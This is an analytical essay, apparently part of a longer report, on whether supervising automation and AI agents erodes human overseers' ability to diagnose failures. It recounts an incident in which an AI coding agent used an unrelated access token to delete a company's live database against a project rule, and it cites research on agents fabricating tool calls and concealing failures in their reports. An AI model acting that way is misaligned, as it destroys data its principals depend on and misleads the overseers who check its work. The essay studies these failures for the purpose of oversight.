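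Most agents in use do not run for long without a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Even with frequent intervention, an agent usually chooses each step between interventions itself, which puts it beyond the boundary where the meta-analysis found the greatest harm. If the generation effect explains that harm, approving an agent's choices will protect overseers less than making some of those choices themselves.

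*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that as agents take on more complex tasks, people will turn from active participants into passive overseers and find it harder to intervene. It adds that agents let people work outside their expertise. The experiments on returning to manual work assumed that participants could do the task by hand, but a manager who has an agent write software she could not have written herself cannot take over the work manually.

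### What is left of the third claim

The third claim in the argument from Bainbridge was that supervising a highly automated system erodes both a person's picture of the system's current state and their practised knowledge of how it works. On the first of these, the evidence supports a narrower claim, that people who have let a machine choose actions tend to do worse when it breaks down and they have to choose for themselves. This is reasonably well established for students, and plausible but barely tested for professionals. The Halden results count against extending it to every fault that occurs while automation is running, because trained crews with a working assistant coped about as well as crews without one.

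These experiments also tested mainly how well people took over a task, and seldom whether they could explain why the automation had failed. An overseer who is slow to resume the work may still be able to find the cause if she knows the system well and has time to look. Experiments with only a few sessions of automation cannot show whether she keeps that knowledge through years of supervision.

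## Diagnostic knowledge without practice

Suppose an engineer runs a payment system by hand for ten years and then spends five years supervising an agent that runs it. She may forget much of what she knew about how the system breaks, and a successor who joins after the agent takes over may never learn it. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls the expert's loss of skill "deskilling" and the beginner's failure to acquire it "never-skilling".

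To show that diagnostic knowledge has faded, researchers have to compare people with their own earlier performance, or with similar people who kept practising. To show that it never formed, they have to compare people who learned with automation to people who learned without it.

### Why knowledge depends on use

Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge from long-term memory efficiently only if they use it often. Her example was a school subject that readers had passed an exam in and not thought about since. Similarly, an operator who has not dealt with a blocked outlet for years may still be able to explain how a blockage affects a column, but fail to think of it while the alarms are sounding.

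Newcomers have a different problem, because this kind of knowledge develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked. An operator who teaches himself to control a plant forms ideas about how the process may behave, uses them to decide what to try, and sees what happens. Bainbridge thought people taught the same facts in a classroom, without practical exercises, would probably not understand much of them. They would not remember much either, because they would not have connected the facts with the situations where they are needed.

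The damage may not show for a long time. The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. If that concern was justified, a company can automate, see no harm for years, and conclude that its staff are supervising well. Similarly, a study could find that today's senior engineers have lost little skill, but that finding might not hold for the engineers who replace them.

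### How skills fade

People who stop using a skill generally get worse at it, but it is hard to say how quickly. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 effects from 35 manuscripts, found an average decay of −0.38, which it classed as moderate. Decay was minimal (−0.08) after gaps of less than a day and ranged from −0.24 to −0.84 after longer gaps, with no clear linear relationship to their length. An employer therefore can't use these averages to calculate how many months an operator can safely go without practice.

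There is less evidence about long gaps than short ones. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger meta-analysis of skills that involve movement, notes that earlier reviews drew on a modest number of studies, mostly of short intervals. But many procedural skills decay significantly within a few weeks, according to Rigg, Gray and colleagues (1982), who included chemical operators among the groups in which researchers had observed this.

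Skills used in the same job can also fade at different rates. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at the mental work, including remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was, and recognising abnormal situations.

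A pilot who supervises an autopilot is still flying in this sense. Airlines expect the crew to check the flight computer's calculations and follow the plane's progress on a chart, which might keep their knowledge fresh. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator and took away some of the automation.

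The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells them how to move the controls turned off. Their navigation was worse. When they had to use radio beacons instead of the flight computer, nearly all could still operate the equipment, but they lost track of the flight. Four did not set the final course printed on their chart, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

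The researchers also gave each pilot three instrument faults, after secretly switching off the system that would have announced them. They scored detection and diagnosis separately, which few studies of automation do. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots took each step.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 |
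| Heading indicator off | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings false | 16 | 15 | 15 |

Across the three faults, pilots noticed the problem in 47 of 48 cases and diagnosed it in 37. They often reached the correct diagnosis late. Twelve pilots followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. All but one followed the false airspeed until the aircraft warned of a stall, and half of them set off that warning at least four times.

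These results are good evidence that experienced pilots can notice a fault and still struggle to diagnose it, but weaker evidence that the pilots had once been better. Nobody had tested the same pilots earlier in their careers, and the study had no comparison group that flew without automation. The case for decay is fairly strong for navigation, since all 16 said they had practised with radio beacons in training and none had kept it up. It is less clear for instrument faults. Seven pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling indications, and they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggested that this training might cover only a few familiar faults.

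They also interrupted the pilots about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. The researchers took this as a sign that pilots keep their skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. But inattention that day could also have caused the errors, however well the pilots had kept their skills.

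### Learning with an AI assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people who work with AI gain knowledge in the first place. They asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave a random half of them an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. The assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could see their code and write a complete, correct solution to either task if asked.

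Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. They had to find and explain errors in code, work out what a piece of code did, and answer questions about the ideas behind the library. The researchers left out questions on writing code because syntax mistakes are easy to fix with a web search or an AI query.

According to Anthropic, where the study was done, programmers who had used the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those who had not averaged 67%, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The group with AI finished roughly two minutes sooner on average, which could easily have been chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program, and nobody with AI did.

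The largest gap was on the debugging questions, which come closest to what an overseer does when an agent's code fails. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to resolve them. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports an average of three errors per person without AI and one with it. Some were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and fixing those gives a programmer the kind of feedback that Bainbridge considered essential. However, the researchers had not planned to compare question types, and a quiz of 14 questions in three categories can include only a few on debugging.

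More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although The Next Web describes them as mostly junior. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. The trial therefore shows that experienced people who use AI can also fail to learn material that is new to them. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. A company that puts only senior staff in charge of its agents may still find that none of those staff know the libraries the agents chose.

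The quiz followed the task immediately, so the trial doesn't show what either group remembered a month later. The participants also had little reason to learn, because they received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could. Engineers with a deadline often work under similar pressure, but someone who expects to maintain the code for years has more reason to understand it.

Another objection, which Goedecke raises in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, is that people who hand tasks to AI may do more of them, even though they learn less from each. If a programmer learns only 75% as much from each task, she has to complete a third more tasks to learn as much overall. Goedecke doubts that anything replaces working through a codebase by hand, and thinks the faster engineer may gain breadth at the expense of depth. Breadth would help her decide which part of a system to suspect,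 but she would need depth to explain why that part was failing.

Goedecke also criticises the choice of GPT-4o, which was already old at the time. GPT-4o could already write both programs, so a more capable model would have given participants at least as much opportunity to skip the work, though it might have explained Trio better. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, because deciding what to ask a chat assistant takes some understanding, and an agent requires fewer questions.

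### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known study of people losing skill when they work with AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the same video and draw a box around anything suspicious.

Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 and used it in some of their examinations. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the results from Budzyń and colleagues, who looked only at the examinations done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

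This was an observational study, and much else changed between the two periods. The second group had fewer women and more sedated patients. The researchers adjusted for such differences and still found a decline, but Zhou points out that they did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been busier. He also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

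A Norwegian trial gives some support to this explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Some of the less experienced doctors did only a few examinations after losing the software, and once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, this group's odds of finding a polyp were almost the same at the end as at the start.

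Among the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were somewhere between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. This makes a large, lasting decline unlikely, though a modest one is still possible. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31%, but the two results are not directly comparable because one study counted adenomas and the other counted polyps.

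Pedersen and colleagues think the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software in their other examinations. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when detection software was running. Doctors who are used to the software marking polyps may look less carefully when it is off, but recover once it is removed permanently. Another possible reason is that the experienced Norwegians never came to rely on the software, because it did not help them find more polyps.

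A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection over three years of software use. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring. But doctors normally improve over three years, and that improvement could have hidden a loss of skill.

All three colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors spot polyps, which doesn't require working out why something has failed. Sánchez's review (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*, separates bounded tasks like this from open-ended diagnostic reasoning, in which a doctor has to combine a patient's history, symptoms and test results into an explanation. The review found that AI improved doctors' performance at bounded tasks. In the one randomised trial of open-ended reasoning that it found, access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to doctors' scores. Because the effects of using AI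 differ this much between the two kinds of task, even a proven decline in spotting polyps would be a poor guide to how well engineers can still explain a failure after years of supervising agents.

### Routine incidents as practice

Engineers on call for a website or a payment service used to investigate most of its failures themselves. AI tools now inspect the alerts, form hypotheses, search the monitoring data and recent software changes, and sometimes apply the fix. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, argues that engineers safely learned how their systems behave and fail by handling routine incidents, and that without this practice they will be less prepared for the rare serious incident that the tools can't solve. Kalache, a former reliability engineer at LinkedIn, has a commercial interest in the problem because he works for Rootly, an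 incident-response company that has helped develop simulated incidents for engineers to practise on.

The argument is plausible even though a new fault will differ from the routine ones. An engineer who has dealt with 20 full disks knows where the system keeps its logs, which services stop when the database does, and how much traffic is normal on a Monday morning. Rasmussen's topographic search requires this knowledge of the system's layout and normal readings, and she can use it to locate a fault she has never seen. How much she learns depends on how she deals with the routine faults, though, and she will learn little about the system if she answers every alert by restarting the server.

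Kalache predicts that the average incident will take less time to resolve, while complex ones will take much longer. Companies could check this against their own records, but a team's average also depends on its mix of incidents. A team that handles 90 routine incidents a year at 20 minutes each and ten hard ones at three hours each averages 36 minutes per incident. If an AI tool takes over the routine incidents, the team's average rises to three hours, although nobody has become worse at the work. Comparing only the incidents that AI fails to solve doesn't remove the problem, because those will get harder as the tools improve. The company would have to compare faults of similar difficulty over a period long enough that some of the on-call engineers had joined after the tools arrived.

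### Whether AI can teach what it takes over

Kalache argues that engineers can't learn to diagnose failures just by asking an AI what it did, much as nobody learns tennis by watching Serena Williams. This holds, in his view, even if the AI can list the signals it examined and explain why it settled on one cause, at any hour and as often as they like. He co-founded a software engineering school where students learned through projects, and Dropbox told him that the graduates it had hired were still too inexperienced at troubleshooting. He then added projects in which students had to diagnose and repair systems he had deliberately broken.

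The coding trial supports the reply more strongly than Kalache does. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
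| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or worked from concepts averaged about 69%, about the same as people without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. The people who gave their debugging to the assistant scored lowest and were also the slowest.

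But the participants chose how to use the assistant. Stronger or more curious programmers may have asked it better questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway, while those who were already confused may have asked it for fixes. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) also notes that the groups are small and that nobody formally tested the differences between them.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several later experiments that found a similar pattern. In one, by Contractor and Reyes, 211 people took supervised tests without AI, and those who had been given an AI assistant beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while people who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains when it was taken away. By contrast, in a set of trials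 with 1,222 participants in total, people who had used AI performed about 0.42 standard deviations worse overall without it. The harm was greatest among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

Giving people AI can therefore raise or lower their ability to work without it, and how they use it is a likely reason. In these experiments, researchers randomly assigned only access to the assistant. To test whether asking for explanations improves learning, they would have to randomly assign people to ask for either explanations or solutions.

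Detection software may teach in a different way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI to three who had learned without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training, those who had learned with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. During training, the software had pointed out suspicious spots as the doctors examined patients, giving them fast feedback on a task they were performing themselves. The researchers thought the frequent alerts had taught them to look more thoroughly.

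This comparison covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so one or two unusually careful doctors among the three who trained with AI could account for the difference. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, an October 2026 review of five randomised trials, treats the effect of AI training on later unaided work as the most important open question.

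In the interviews reported in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), one junior developer called AI "a tutor that's there for you", but most thought they learned less deeply with it than by reading, researching and making mistakes. Another expected never to become as good a programmer as someone who had grown up without it. People can misjudge how much they have learned, but in the coding trial, the group without AI both reported learning more and scored higher on the quiz.

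Kalache's tennis comparison is only partly fair to the people who learned well with AI. In the coding trial, seven of those 12 people asked about concepts but wrote their own programs and fixed their own errors, so they got practice as well as explanations. An engineer who lets an agent resolve an incident and then asks how it did so gets only an explanation. She is more like the two participants who had the assistant write the code and asked about it afterwards. Those two had the highest average score in the AI group, but two people are far too few to settle whether she would learn enough to diagnose the next incident herself.

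## Tracing a fault through an AI pipeline

The fourth claim in the argument from Bainbridge is that agentic pipelines share the features of automated plants that leave overseers less able to diagnose failures. In both, the overseer mostly watches and approves. But investigating a pipeline differs from investigating a plant. Some of the differences make a fault harder to find, while others remove difficulties that the operators at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven faced.

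### Plants and pipelines

Rasmussen's topographic search needs a normal state to compare with, and an AI pipeline may not have one. A plant's layout stays the same from day to day, so anyone who knew the Milford Haven plant knew that liquid should leave the debutaniser through valve B. An agent works out its steps during the run, and two runs of the same task may use different tools in a different order. The overseer therefore has to establish what the agents did before looking for the fault.

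Physical laws also help a plant operator, since a mass balance can expose a shut valve that nobody suspected. In an AI pipeline, counting rows catches only missing or duplicated ones, and no comparable law ensures that a sentence keeps its meaning when one agent summarises it for another.

An error in a summary looks like any other text, and the next agent may build on it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that produced a confident probability even though its later stages had not checked whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) expects tool errors to be easy to detect, because the record of the call carries an error status. But *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that wrong runs often finish without any such signal.

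A plant's instruments are mostly separate from the equipment the operator suspects. If she doubts a level gauge, she can compare it with the flow meters. In an AI pipeline, the surrounding software usually records the tool calls and their results, but the agent writes the plan, the reasoning and the progress reports. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) studies fabricated tool use, in which an agent reports using a tool it never called. The overseer can detect this by looking for the call in the software's independent record.

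A second agent is a less reliable check, because it may work from the first agent's output. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that an unchecked error can pass from agent to agent this way. Agreement between agents is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

In some ways, a pipeline is easier to diagnose than a physical plant. At Milford Haven, alarms scrolled off the screen while the operators were busy, but a pipeline's trace remains available if someone has set up the recording properly. An overseer can search it for a word or compare it with the trace of a successful run. She can also copy the pipeline into a test environment, change one step and run it again, which is impossible with a damaged reactor.

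A good trace therefore weakens the part of the fourth claim that concerns an up-to-date understanding of the system. But the overseer still needs to know enough to recognise a mistake when she reads it.

### A wrong report in six steps

An invented example shows how much reading a diagnosis may take. A furniture shop asks a pipeline whether its new warehouse delivers faster than its old one. According to the shop's data guide, the old warehouse records delivery times in calendar days and the new one in working days. The agent that reads the guide misses this difference and notes that all times are in calendar days.

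| Step | What happens | Words in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A planner divides up the work | 300 |
| 2 | A reader opens the guide (2,400 words) and writes a note about it (100 words) | 2,500 |
| 3 | An extractor reads 12,000 delivery records, keeps 11,800 and rejects 200 | 900 |
| 4 | An analyst finds average times of 5.6 days for the old warehouse and 4.2 for the new one | 700 |
| 5 | A checker recalculates the averages and gets the same figures | 600 |
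| 6 | A writer reports that the new warehouse is 25% faster | 500 |

With a five-day working week, 4.2 working days are about 5.9 calendar days, so the new warehouse is in fact slightly slower. Nothing in the run reveals the error. The row counts balance, the arithmetic is correct, and the checker confirms the averages because it relies on the same note. But customers of the new warehouse keep complaining about slow deliveries, so the manager asks an engineer to find out whether the report is wrong.

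If the engineer reads forwards, she reaches the end of step 2 after 2,800 words, about half the trace. To spot the mistake there, she has to compare the note with the guide, and she has no reason yet to check the units more closely than any other detail. If she misses it, she will read the remaining 2,700 words without finding another mistake, because every later step follows correctly from the note.

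If she reads backwards, she starts with the claim she doubts. The 25% in the report (500 words) comes from the analyst's averages (700 words), which depend on the extracted records and on the note about what the numbers mean. She finds the fault when she checks the note (100 words) against the relevant entry in the guide (another 100), having read 1,400 words in total. If she goes through the extraction before the note, she reads 2,300. She reads less because she follows only what the doubtful claim depends on. She can do this only if the trace shows where each agent got its information.

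To test her diagnosis by replay, she can restore the pipeline to its state after step 2, correct the note, and rerun steps 3 to 6. This adds about 600 words of reading, for the corrected note and the new report. If the new report shows that the new warehouse is slower, she has good evidence that the original note caused the fault.

Replay can also help if she doesn't suspect a particular step. She could rerun step 2 five times and compare the notes, which would mean reading 500 words, and any difference in units would show her where to look. But if the agent misreads the guide the same way every time, the notes will match and the comparison won't reveal the error.

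A single rerun is weak evidence because agents can behave differently from one run to the next. Suppose the pipeline would handle the working days correctly in three runs out of ten even without her edit to the note. One correct report after the edit could then easily be luck. She needs to run the pipeline several times with each version of the note and compare how often each succeeds.

However she searches, it helps to know that businesses count days in more than one way. Someone who has arranged deliveries would probably think of this quickly. The fourth claim is more convincing for this kind of knowledge, because people learn it by doing the work the pipeline has taken over, and even a complete trace doesn't contain it.

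### When a replay differs from the original

Replaying a run establishes the cause of a failure more reliably than reading its trace, but only if the replay starts from the same state the original run was in at that point. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a reader cannot tell from a finished trace whether an event caused the failure or merely happened in the same run. They say that anyone who blames an event in an agent's history should therefore continue the run from that point with only that event changed, and should also measure how faithfully they restored the run.

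In their own test, they used a fixed procedure in place of an AI model, in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved the environment at 24 points and later restored it. Five restored copies agreed with one another at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time.

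The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool call would fail next. Once the researchers saved and restored that too, every copy matched the original. An engineer who compared the copies only with one another would have found them identical and missed the problem.

The differences did not change the final result in any run, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether such differences would change the behaviour of a real model. They also warn that exact replay may be impossible for models that run on another company's servers, in which case researchers have to compare many runs statistically.

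Tracing a fault is also harder when an agent has changed something outside its own records, such as a file. If the engineer corrects the agent's history but leaves the damaged files, the agent continues from a combination of history and files that would not normally occur. To learn what the original mistake caused, she has to restore both the history and the files to their state before the mistake.

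### Failure attribution

Researchers have been trying to automate this search since 2025. They call it failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step that caused a pipeline's failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a mistake in a failed run as decisive if the run would have succeeded had someone corrected that step and the later steps followed from the correction. If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause.

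Under this rule, the decisive error in the warehouse example is the misread note at step 2. The checker's work at step 5 arguably meets the condition too, because going back to the guide would have prevented the wrong report. The decisive error is useful to search for, but it isn't always the best thing to repair. Here the shop might gain more by improving the checker, which could then catch other misreadings.

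Zhang and colleagues tested models on their Who&When dataset, which contains 184 failures from 127 systems. Of these, 126 come from systems that a program assembled for individual questions, with logs of at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, the system whose five agents exchanged 90 messages about presidents' birthplaces, with logs of up to 130 steps.

Three experts divided the failures among themselves, discussed the uncertain cases, and checked one another's answers until they agreed. They spent about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the cases. They sometimes visited the websites an agent had used, to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

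The models either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until they found a mistake, or repeatedly split it in half and kept the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for naming the agent at fault, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step was best for naming the step where the mistake occurred, but its accuracy was only 14.2%. It also used about 88,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per failure on the Magentic-One logs, compared with 17,000 for reading everything at once.

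By October 2026, Liao, Zhai and colleagues had raised these scores considerably with a method much like the engineer's backward search (*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*). Their program finds the step where the failure becomes visible, traces the information that step depended on, and marks where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This yields at most four possible causes, and a model judges which one, if corrected, would have saved the run.

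The table gives the percentage of failures for which each method identified the right agent or the right step without access to the correct answer to the original task. For 2025, each column shows the best result from the three ways of searching.

| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
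| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 53.4 | 8.8 | 51.1 | 16.6 |
| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

In 2025, even the best method was worse than random guessing at finding the faulty step in short logs. Both sets of results come from GPT-4o, so the improvement is due to better searching. When Liao and colleagues removed the part of the program that traces how errors spread, its step accuracy on Magentic-One fell from 32.8% to 1.7%. With the full method, three newer open-weight models did somewhat worse than GPT-4o. The comparison did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

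A program with these scores can suggest where an overseer should start reading, but she would still need to check its answer. Even a near miss can save her time. *DeFA* (2026) reports that three models, questioned step by step, found the exact step in 22% to 27% of the Who&When failures and came within three steps in about 60%. However, about two-thirds of the logs have no more than ten steps, which makes it easier to come within three.

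The scores also depend on what counts as the right answer. The experts judged what a correction would have done without rerunning the systems, and the program's final check relies on the same kind of judgement. In a later dataset, Who&When Pro, the cause of each failure is known. *ReCast* (2026) reports that researchers created its 12,326 failures by planting a single error in each successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

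Knowing what kind of failure occurred is useful too. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure developed from 150 traces. It groups them into faults in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. Experts each spent more than 20 hours on the traces, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.88 out of a possible 1. A model whose labels had matched the experts' with 94% accuracy then classified 1,642 traces.

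People and models can evidently recognise these kinds of failure fairly consistently, but labelling a failure doesn't establish its cause. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, the MAST researchers often found failures of checking in successful runs. MAST also doesn't measure accuracy by agent or step, so its 94% is not comparable with the Who&When scores.

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) set the broader task of finding and classifying every error in a trace. Their 148 traces contain 841 errors. An expert needed 30 to 40 minutes to mark up one trace, and four rounds of checking brought the total to about two hours. In a sample of 63 traces, reviewers changed 5% to 6% of the entries. This suggests good agreement, although reviewers may accept an existing label they would not have chosen themselves.

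The best model in that 2025 test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the location and the type of error 18% of the time for question-answering runs and 5% for software repairs. On location alone, it scored 55% and 24%. Part of the difficulty was the length of the traces, which averaged about 287,000 tokens for question answering and about 617,000 for software repairs, including the formatting of the raw files. Three of the eight models could not process the longer ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

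Who&When also doesn't test whether an overseer would notice a failure, because every run in it is already known to have failed. In the warehouse example, nobody would have started looking for a fault if customers had not complained.

### What an agent writes about itself

An agent's written reasoning can be a good place to look for a fault. The mistaken assumption appears explicitly in the warehouse note, where an overseer can find it and compare it with the guide. The reasoning is weaker evidence of why the agent acted. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and in which their reports concealed failures. An overseer who finds no mention of a shortcut therefore can't conclude that the agent took none.

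How far an overseer can rely on an agent's statement depends on what else can confirm it. If the agent writes that it opened a file, the tool record shows whether it did. If it writes that the file contains a certain rule, the overseer can read the file. But if it writes that it chose one supplier because of a low price, neither the tool record nor the file can confirm this. The overseer would have to change the price, rerun the step several times, and see whether the choice changes.

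Explanations that an agent gives after a failure need even more caution. The model writes them from the instructions and records available to it, much as another reader of the trace might, and the wording of the question can influence the answer. Such an explanation may still be correct, and may point to something the overseer missed, but it is best treated as a hypothesis.

### The PocketOS deletion

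In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account about 30 hours later, and Railway, which hosted the database, followed with its own. Each company had an interest in where the blame fell, but their accounts agree on how the deletion happened.

Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes a routine job on the afternoon of Friday, 24 April. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it encountered a mismatch in login credentials, it set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single command, which deleted the volume and the live database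 on it in nine seconds.

Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, reports that Crane was watching from his computer when he began receiving texts because systems were going down, and he wondered what had just happened. Within ten minutes of the deletion, he contacted Railway's chief executive, who replied that it "shouldn't be possible".

The immediate cause can be established without relying on the agent's account. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the same command as Crane and confirms that Railway's system accepted it. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but a command sent directly to its API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

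Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It added that it had broken a rule against taking destructive actions without being asked. Crane called this a confession and treated it as the agent's testimony.

Other records support parts of the agent's answer. The rule it quoted was consistent with the project's instructions, and Crane had not asked for a deletion. No record can confirm that the agent "guessed", because it wrote this only after the database was gone and Crane had demanded an explanation. A better test would be to recreate the task many times with a harmless copy of the data, give the agent documentation stating that both environments share the volume, and see whether it still deletes the volume. Neither company's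 account mentions such a test.

The answer also didn't explain why the token could delete a database. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and didn't know that it gave access to everything in his account. He believed that Railway offered no narrower kind of token. Abdelwahab writes that narrower ones existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. In either case, someone could store such a powerful token without realising what it could do, but the fixes would be different.

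The two accounts differ most on the backups. Railway's documentation stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and Crane concluded that his were gone. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

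In fact, Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on screen, and that Railway later recovered all the data. The screen made a recoverable loss look permanent, whereas misleading indications at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven made a dangerous situation look safer than it was.

It was therefore much easier to find the command that deleted the database than to find out what data remained. Even a perfect trace of the agent's run could not have shown what remained, because that depended on how Railway stored its backups. Crane was an experienced developer, and nothing in his account suggests that he had once known what the token could do, or about the offsite backups, and then forgotten. The incident is good evidence that overseers need to understand the systems their agents can reach, but not that supervising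 agents had eroded Crane's understanding of them.

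## How well people catch and explain agents' errors

Jer Crane found out about the PocketOS deletion within minutes because systems went down and people texted him. Overseers get no such warning when a defect is silent. Researchers have recently begun to measure how often people notice such defects, but they have gathered much less evidence on whether people can explain an agent's error once they notice it.

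### An agent that was sometimes wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* began with interviews of 12 regular AI users, including students and working professionals. They said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or once the AI had been right several times. One scrolled through YouTube while an agent worked. Some knew they were being careless and accepted it, while others realised only afterwards, including one who found that the AI had cited an article that did not exist. Because users can't report lapses they never noticed, the researchers also ran an experiment.

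In the study, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, had a silent defect in another, and had an obvious defect in the third. Participants' code had to pass an automatic check before they could hand it in. Code with the silent defect passed, but code with the obvious defect failed, and a comment explained the problem. All participants were warned in the instructions that the check covered only basic functionality.

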